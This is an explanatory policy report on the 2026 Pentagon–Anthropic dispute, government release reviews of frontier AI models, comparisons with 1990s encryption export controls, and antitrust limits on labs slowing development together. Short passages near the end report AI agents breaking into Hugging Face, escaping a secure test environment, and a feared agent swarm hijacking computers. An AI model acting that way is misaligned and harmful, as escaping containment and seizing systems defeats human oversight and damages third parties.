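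Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Only the first measure, which would exclude Anthropic, depended on other companies being able to replace it.

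Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

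President Trump responded the next afternoon, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Late that evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

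The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Claude and was using the designation partly as leverage.

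Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the contract's maximum value of $200 million. According to Scientific American, a senior official had said before the deadline that the administration would make sure the company would "pay a price".

### Did OpenAI keep equivalent limits?

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defends the deal as having more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but limits surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes automated decisions. The table compares the terms on the two disputed uses.

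| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms after its changes of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract only, with no view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Contract, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

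OpenAI has a good argument that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying its limits, while OpenAI expects to check independently. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, which it argues keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model running on the weapon itself.

However, the wording of OpenAI's limits is weaker. Its original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention purchased data, the example Amodei had used. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the first version left "legitimate questions unanswered". On 2 March, OpenAI announced new language that covers purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would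 need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to the changes after a backlash but had not yet formally signed them.

Critics were still not satisfied. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages had raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. The new language bans "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so whether it covers a search that collects Americans' data incidentally is open to dispute. The weapons clause depends on when Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the limits, because its contract refers to those in force when it signed.

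OpenAI's limits could therefore be as strong as Anthropic's in practice, but only if its filters and staff work as it describes. Outsiders have little chance of checking this on a classified network.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. A commander who depends on a model needs to know it will be available during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

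Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions and that the Pentagon may choose other suppliers. It offered to help with a transition. But it held that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for certain uses, especially if it thinks the product will fail at them.

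Both sides therefore accepted that the Pentagon could end the contract, but they disagreed over whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing. The Pentagon's concern about reliability is a good reason to find another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth barred defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States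 Department of War*. The two courts then reached opposite final decisions.

| | Court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic on almost every claim, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism | A supplier can be a supply chain risk without any hostile intent |

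Judge Lin found that the evidence did not support the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its model. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude once it is on a Pentagon system, and the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance while the same two limits were in force.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended heavily on two verbs in the 2018 law, which covers suppliers that might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, so Anthropic's motives did not matter.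 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion.

Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. That reading could affect OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI runs filters that can enforce its limits, while Anthropic had only a contract. A developer worried about designation would then have a reason to drop the technical safeguards that make its promises credible.

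On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November.

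For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and its business with defence contractors that is unrelated to their Pentagon work. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

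### Pressure to conform and signs of solidarity

Anthropic's main rivals accepted the Pentagon's basic terms. According to headlines collected in FeedBagel's *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems*, the Pentagon signed classified AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Reflection, and Google's reportedly allows "any lawful" government purpose. In August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon and Anthropic had been discussing a new use of Claude on that platform when their dispute began.

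The designation cannot explain all of this, because Hegseth had demanded the lawful-use clause from every supplier, and xAI had accepted it, before he designated Anthropic. The prospect of winning or losing a contract may have been enough to persuade xAI. For companies that signed later, the designation showed that they could lose much more than one contract by refusing.

Anthropic also had support across the industry. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked it to offer every AI company the same contract terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and almost 500 employees of the two companies signed a letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. Four technology trade associations, including CCIA, also filed a joint brief. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials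 warned that the appeals court's decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

Despite this solidarity, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, arguing that it would calm relations between the government and AI companies. The deal gave the Pentagon another supplier within hours of the designation, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. In the example above, Y has to turn down the contract to protect a shared limit, which is much harder than objecting to how the government treats X.

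Anthropic regained some leverage in April when it announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that its rivals' models lacked. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites press reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. The Pentagon still did not withdraw the designation.

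This gives even a cautious developer a reason to race. The government can easily replace a company that is level with its rivals, so a company is better able to insist on limits if it is clearly ahead. The disputed limits concerned how the military could use Claude, so dropping them would not by itself have made Anthropic develop models faster. But a buyer could use the same method against safeguards that do slow development, such as long testing before release.

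### Which chilling effects have appeared

Anthropic and its supporters predicted that the government's actions would frighten customers, other suppliers and people who speak publicly about AI risks. Judge Lin's order records some early effects.

| Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers would leave Anthropic | More than 100 business customers raised concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration |
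| Anthropic would lose billions in revenue | No evidence of a loss on that scale, and the company's valuation rose |
| Other developers would give up limits | Rivals accepted lawful-use terms, but OpenAI tightened its limits after public criticism |
| Companies would avoid defence work | Trade associations reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, but the largest developers signed new deals |
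| AI workers would stop discussing risks openly | Employees signed letters and court briefs, and Anthropic continued to speak publicly |

The commercial effects on Anthropic are the best documented. They were limited because Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures after less than a month, so they do not show what a lasting ban would have done. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, which makes it harder to isolate the designation's later effects.

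Self-censorship is much harder to measure than public objection. Employees who decide not to sign a letter leave no visible trace, and a company can quietly leave a limit out of its first draft contract. The best evidence would be the contracts, including drafts from before and after the designation. Some records are now public because The Intercept sued for them, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, but the terms of classified work will probably remain the hardest to obtain.

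## Government control over the release of AI models

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how one customer could use a model, but in June 2026 the US government also began to influence whether anyone could use one. In a release review, officials examine a model before the public can use it. For products such as medicines, a law sets out what the company must prove and who decides. The United States has no such law for AI, but officials found other ways to delay a release.

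### Delaying a release without a licensing law

The mildest method is early access, in which a developer lets officials test its model and raise concerns before launch. The developer can still launch on schedule.

Officials can also ask a company to postpone a launch or limit it to certain customers. The company can refuse an informal request, but it has to consider how the government could respond, such as by withholding contracts.

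If the company refuses, officials can use export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company gives controlled technology to foreigners, and its "deemed export" rule extends this requirement to many foreigners living in the United States. A developer with customers around the world and engineers from many countries can hardly operate under these rules.

The legal basis for using export controls this way is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's answers do not exist until a user asks for them, and that the Commerce Department does not treat potential access to them as a release of technology. The diffusion rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 would have put model weights on the control list.

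### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological advantage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model and that the final order reduced the period to 30 days.

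The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system. It works in this order:

- Agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies.
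- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The America First Policy Institute presents the order as a standard version of what companies already did, citing an OpenAI programme that gives trusted cybersecurity defenders early access to models.

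### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

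Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not restrict. Its older models stayed available.

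Transformer argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and knew the directive would have that effect. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That explanation supports Transformer's reading because it has little to do with users' nationality.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence because it had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their tests.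 Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks harmless programming requests more often.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. But it argued that the standard behind the directive would stop every developer from releasing new models if the government applied it to the whole industry.

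### OpenAI's limited release

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

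OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the best path to a wide release within weeks. The administration cleared that release on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen the government impose export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI certainly took note, and describes the controls as an implicit threat against all future frontier models. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to that threat, although it had already been briefing officials on its plans and might have agreed anyway.

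### A framework that few people have read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People who attended the industry briefings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. During the 30 days, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.

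In September, companies still did not know how to start a review or who would carry it out, according to Axios. One source said the definition of a frontier model amounted to a developer knowing when it is making one.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages that month, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

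Secrecy could keep attackers from learning what the government tests for, but that would justify hiding the tests rather than the procedure. A columnist for Semafor suspects that the government has little to hide yet, because methods for judging these models are still primitive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly argued in June that the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release.

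Secret rules also favour the companies that discussed them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules. A small company nearing the frontier would have to guess what officials want, while OpenAI and Anthropic can ask them.

### Does the United States now license AI models?

By the end of June many commentators thought that the US government controlled the release of AI models in practice, if not in law. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic was not a special case. In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access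 and decides when the public can use a model.

The main objection is legal. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. However, a company can lose months of sales even if it wins in court, so it may comply even when it expects to win.

That summer, the government acted like a licensing body when it stopped one release and cleared another. But a normal licensing law also gives applicants published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Without these, officials can more easily favour one company over another. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one developer's model while allowing the release of a rival's, perhaps because his family had invested in the rival. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and review by judges.

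The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable. It argues that the classified benchmark is the foundation a workable compulsory system would need, and a stronger one than Biden's 2023 order provided.

### What release controls do to the race

An order against one developer gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days while competing models stayed on sale. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If releasing late hurt a developer as much as finishing late does in that model, a 30-day delay for one of three equal developers would cut its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 31.7%. A 30-day delay for all three would leave their chances unchanged.

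The loss from one delay is small, but a company that expects officials to single it out repeatedly has bad incentives to build a bigger lead, so that it can withstand the delays, or to work on pleasing officials instead of on safety.

When a review covers every developer, no developer has to fear that a rival will launch before it has finished testing, so each can use the month to find and fix problems. The American framework achieves this only in part, because participation is voluntary and open models are exempt. A company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, although it would then give up much of the revenue that a closed model earns.

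Even a review that covers everyone does not slow development, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one.

Unpredictable intervention may even encourage a developer to keep its best model to itself. Suppose that releasing a model now is worth $10 billion to a developer, while using it privately for three months to speed up its own research and then releasing it is worth $9 billion in total. The developer would release it now. But if there is a 20% chance that the government will shut down an early release at a cost of $6 billion to the developer, and waiting three months would remove that risk, releasing now is worth only $8.8 billion on average, so the developer would wait. If the government instead required a fixed 30-day review that cost the developer $0.5 billion, releasing after the review would be worth $9.5 billion, and the developer would still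 choose that over three months of private use.

The framework's limit on employees' access would prevent some private use, but only during the review. Because officials asked for models that were nearly ready, a company can use a model internally for months before submitting it. The limit also gives the company a reason to submit late, since its employees' access is restricted once the review begins.

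Longer private use would make it harder for rivals to pace one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, voluntary pacing can break down if companies take too long to see what their rivals have built. Government reviewers could shorten that delay by telling other developers how far a model has advanced, but the order requires them to protect companies' confidential information. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute raised a related concern about the public, saying "we wouldn't know" if companies build harmful capabilities and governments or other privileged users have access to them.

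The evidence for these effects is uneven. Customers certainly lost access, Anthropic changed its safeguards and gave the government new commitments, and OpenAI narrowed its launch. There is also evidence that companies are uncertain. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, describes an industry "reeling", with some companies longing for Biden-style regulation. It is not known how many customers moved from Anthropic to its rivals during the suspension.

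The shift towards private use is still hypothetical. In June both companies instead pressed for the widest release they could get as soon as possible. They need revenue to pay for computing power, which limits how long they can keep a model private.

### How other countries reacted

The directive made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British customers lost access to the model three days after it came out.

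In *Sovereign by necessity* (August 2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that countries without a frontier developer will increasingly need frontier models to defend their networks, and that the United States has now shown it can withdraw those models within days. Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries can respond by building a national model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could afford a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money three years later.

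They recommend several cheaper measures instead. A country can negotiate guarantees of access, run models in its own data centres, share facilities with its neighbours and keep open models in reserve. It should also train specialists and fix ordinary security weaknesses, which still account for most successful break-ins.

An open model can serve as a backup, but a less capable one. In a simulated attack on a company network, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Relying on Kimi K3 also carries political risk because, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump administration has considered several ways to restrict or discourage the use of Chinese models.

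Analysts outside the United States also saw a change in who decides on access to AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes these decisions moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* examines what the American order means for access and for countries' control over their own AI.

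If several countries did build frontier models, more developers would be competing, and in Gan's model each extra developer raises the risk. Frontier models are expensive to build, so the more likely result is that more countries will keep Chinese open models available. That would reduce Washington's leverage over them without adding any frontier developers.

### Do delays help Chinese developers?

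RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned in June that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling competing models abroad. The August framework exempts open models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, while American companies with closed models face a review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

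Exempting open models may make little difference. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, so a Chinese developer could ignore it even if it covered open models. The United States would need other measures to keep Chinese models out of its market, and it has no direct power over their release in China.

A delay helps Chinese companies more with sales than with research. If every American release came 30 days later, a six-month gap between release dates would shrink to five months, but Chinese developers would know no more than before. They might learn more slowly, since nobody can distil a model that is not yet available. Foreign customers, however, cannot buy a model until it is released, and some may prefer a slightly weaker one that no government can switch off. Nineteen days was too short a period to tell how many would change supplier.

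### Encryption in the 1990s

An older US export control, on encryption software, lasted long enough for customers and competitors to respond. Encryption software scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 it readily approved exports of mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

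Companies responded by making two versions. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. The domestic version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys. Americans had to declare that they were entitled to download it, and many used the weaker version instead. As with Fable 5, a rule aimed at foreigners also left many Americans with a worse product.

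Export-strength keys soon proved easy to break, and the government raised the limit in steps.

| Date | Keys that companies could readily export | How quickly researchers broke such a key |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | 8 days in 1995, and 3.5 hours in 1997 |
| January 1997 | 56 bits, if the company promised to build a way for the government to recover keys | 56 hours in July 1998 |
| December 1998 | 56 bits without that promise | 22 hours in January 1999 |
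| January 2000 | Any length in retail products, after one technical review | Not practical at 128 bits |

Foreign companies supplied the strong encryption that American companies were restricted from exporting. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that provided full-strength encryption to customers whose American browsers had only a weak version. Some American programs also reached users abroad. The publishers of PGP, an email encryption program, printed its source code in books, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program.

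Foreign competition was one of several reasons the government gave way. Online shopping needed strong encryption, software companies lobbied hard, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the controls on source code violated free speech. The United States had also tried to make its policy less unilateral. In 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but governments applied the limit unevenly.

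In 2015, long after the export rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

Frontier AI is much harder to replace than encryption was. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while a frontier model needs enormous computing power. The American government also has more control over a model that runs in the cloud than it had over a browser already installed in Germany, which it could not switch off. But if Washington barred foreign customers from the best American models for a year, they could turn at once to existing Chinese open models that are only a few months behind.

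## Cooperation between rival companies under government policy

Frontier developers could test their models together, or slow down together, without a government ordering them to, but competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) determines whether they may. Each government writes and enforces its own competition law, so it can influence the race by deciding which agreements between rivals to tolerate, even if it passes no AI law.

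### What rivals can do together

Some rival AI companies already cooperate. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary agreement to share information. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the forum has published very little about how the agreement works. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

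The table lists the main forms of cooperation that Felstead discusses, with a rough estimate of the legal risk of each in the United States. The actual risk depends on the terms of each agreement.

| Form of cooperation | What it could achieve | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Other companies adopt good techniques sooner | Low |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Other companies avoid the same mistake | Low, if reports leave out commercial plans |
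| Testing each other's models | Testers find dangers that the developer missed | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Pooling computing power for safety tests | Smaller companies can run demanding tests | Moderate, because rivals learn about each other's resources |
| Setting technical standards | The least careful companies improve | Moderate, because a standard can keep out newcomers |
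| Agreeing to pause or slow down | Everyone gets time to investigate a danger | High |

### Why an agreement to slow down is riskier than shared research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Courts would normally apply this more lenient test to joint safety research.

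A joint slowdown might violate antitrust law. Felstead considers a scheme in which a company tells its rivals when one of its models fails a safety test, and all of them stop developing similar models until they have adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

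Good motives may not protect companies that agree to restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should be banned from competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, which is close to what developers argue when they say that racing makes AI unsafe. Developers would have a better chance if they could show that a joint standard improves what customers buy, for example by making models more reliable.

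The law applies to agreements, so a company may slow down by itself, though the distinction can be fine. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance.

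Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a joint slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less to each of 50 million customers, they would lose $1.2 billion over a year, and a court could award them $3.6 billion.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this danger for joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, or $1.2 billion in this example. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help companies that share safety research but probably not those that agree on a pace of development.

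A law that slowed every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with each other. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law, even one that would reduce competition. A government that wants a slower race can either impose a common rule itself or make it legally safer for companies to agree on one.

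### The calls for pacing in September 2026

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September for two reasons. AI was helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress sharply since about that summer. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

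Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

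Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. More than 1,300 computer scientists added to the pressure that month with an open letter. AI stocks fell in response. Martin notes that a slowdown could affect the whole economy, because forecasters expected AI investment to reach as much as 2.5% of US economic output the following year.

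The companies differed over whether they needed legal protection. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that OpenAI could begin without an exemption or new legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them. They alleged that the four rivals had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint traces the alleged agreement to a July statement by senior staff at several laboratories. The staff described "intense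 competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. OpenAI paused by itself that month. Fortune reported that it was stopping training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

The suit's weak point is the alleged agreement. Three executives publicly welcomed a fourth's proposal, but none of their replies, as reported, committed a company to a particular speed or date. The harm to customers is also uncertain. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to customers, who get more use of existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. Gan does not claim that customers would gain overall. Even a weak lawsuit can still discourage companies from discussing pace in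 detail, since those talks would give plaintiffs much better evidence.

### What US authorities have said

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. They issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 as outdated. By July 2026 they were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

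The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave the administration's first public reaction to Amodei's request on 15 September. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an antitrust exemption and new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect existing companies from new challengers. But Ferguson does not oppose all guidance, since he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

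Another senior US official was more neutral that month, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The administration's tone later hardened. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

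These statements show that officials distrust the companies' motives, but they do not make clear which safety talks are lawful. A developer still has to guess whether it may show a rival an unreleased model, or whether two companies may agree to delay training after a dangerous test result.

### The proposed exemptions

Several proposals would make the law clearer, but most of them protect shared information rather than a shared pace.

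| Proposal | What it would protect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A bill by Senators Banks and Schiff, July 2026 | Sharing information about threats | Does not cover agreements on pace |
| An AI version of the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (Felstead) | Sharing information about the risks of frontier models | Does not cover agreements on pace |
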